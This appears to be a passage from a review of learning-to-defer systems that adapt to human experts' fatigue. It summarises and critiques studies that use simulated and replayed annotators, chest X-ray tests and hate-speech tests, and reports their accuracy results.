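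Mou and colleagues built two versions that let it change. One learns a separate rule for each step of a session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, a model with a memory, and also takes in whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested both with simulated experts that copied the accuracy curves of the three picture labellers described earlier. The table shows how often the expert and system together were right.

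| Annotator copied | Standard method | Separate rule for each step | Model with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the model with memory beat the standard method by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last difference could be due to chance. They had calculated the accuracy curves from these same answers, so the replay does not show that the system can predict when a new person will tire.

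The model with memory also seems to have learned mainly when each annotator usually got worse, not how to detect a decline as it happened. It lost at most 0.36 points without any information about the annotator's recent answers. This information was more useful when the annotator behaved unexpectedly, adding 0.58 points for annotator 454 during a temporary 15-point drop that had not occurred in training. But when the session ran past its usual length and annotator 54's accuracy was 10 points lower than expected, the model with memory did 1.6 points worse than the standard method.

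For a test with chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist using records of how residents' reports changed over the working week. At a realistic size, the changes were too small to affect which cases the system should pass on, so the researchers amplified them. They then measured how well the scores separated images with a finding from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.792 with the standard method to about 0.836. In a third test, on hate speech, the expert's accuracy followed three invented curves, and the model with memory gained 0.9 to 1.4 points. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the method with real clinicians or moderators.

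### Methods tested on assumed fatigue

Some other methods rely entirely on assumed fatigue. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) assume that a person's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve as they handle more cases. Because each case tires the person, the system learns to save them for the cases where they will help most. It beat earlier methods on all four image datasets. On the one with 100 categories, its average accuracy across different divisions of the work was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the next best method.

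The assumed decline on that dataset is steep. A simulated person peaks at 80% to 100% accuracy and would fall to 40% to 50% if they labelled all 200 pictures in a session. Very few of the real picture labellers lost even 10 points between the two halves of an equally long session, although they chose from 10 categories instead of 100. When Zhang and colleagues made the simulated person's accuracy nearly constant, dividing the work between person and system was no better than giving it all to one of them.

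Zhang and colleagues also describe a "real-world" test, but its participants were simulated. The researchers took a published curve in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to the simulated participants as they classified images of colon tissue.

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis, tested a system that chooses annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The annotators were simulated, and fatigue was set to reduce their performance by 2% or 4%. The system reduced labelling errors, as one would expect when tired annotators are simulated to perform worse and the system has data on who is tired. With real annotators, it would have to measure their fatigue first.

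A system that stops asking tired people for feedback cannot detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending the expert an occasional case. Similarly, a rater whose weight has dropped to zero should still get occasional anchor items, or the weight will stay at zero after they have rested.
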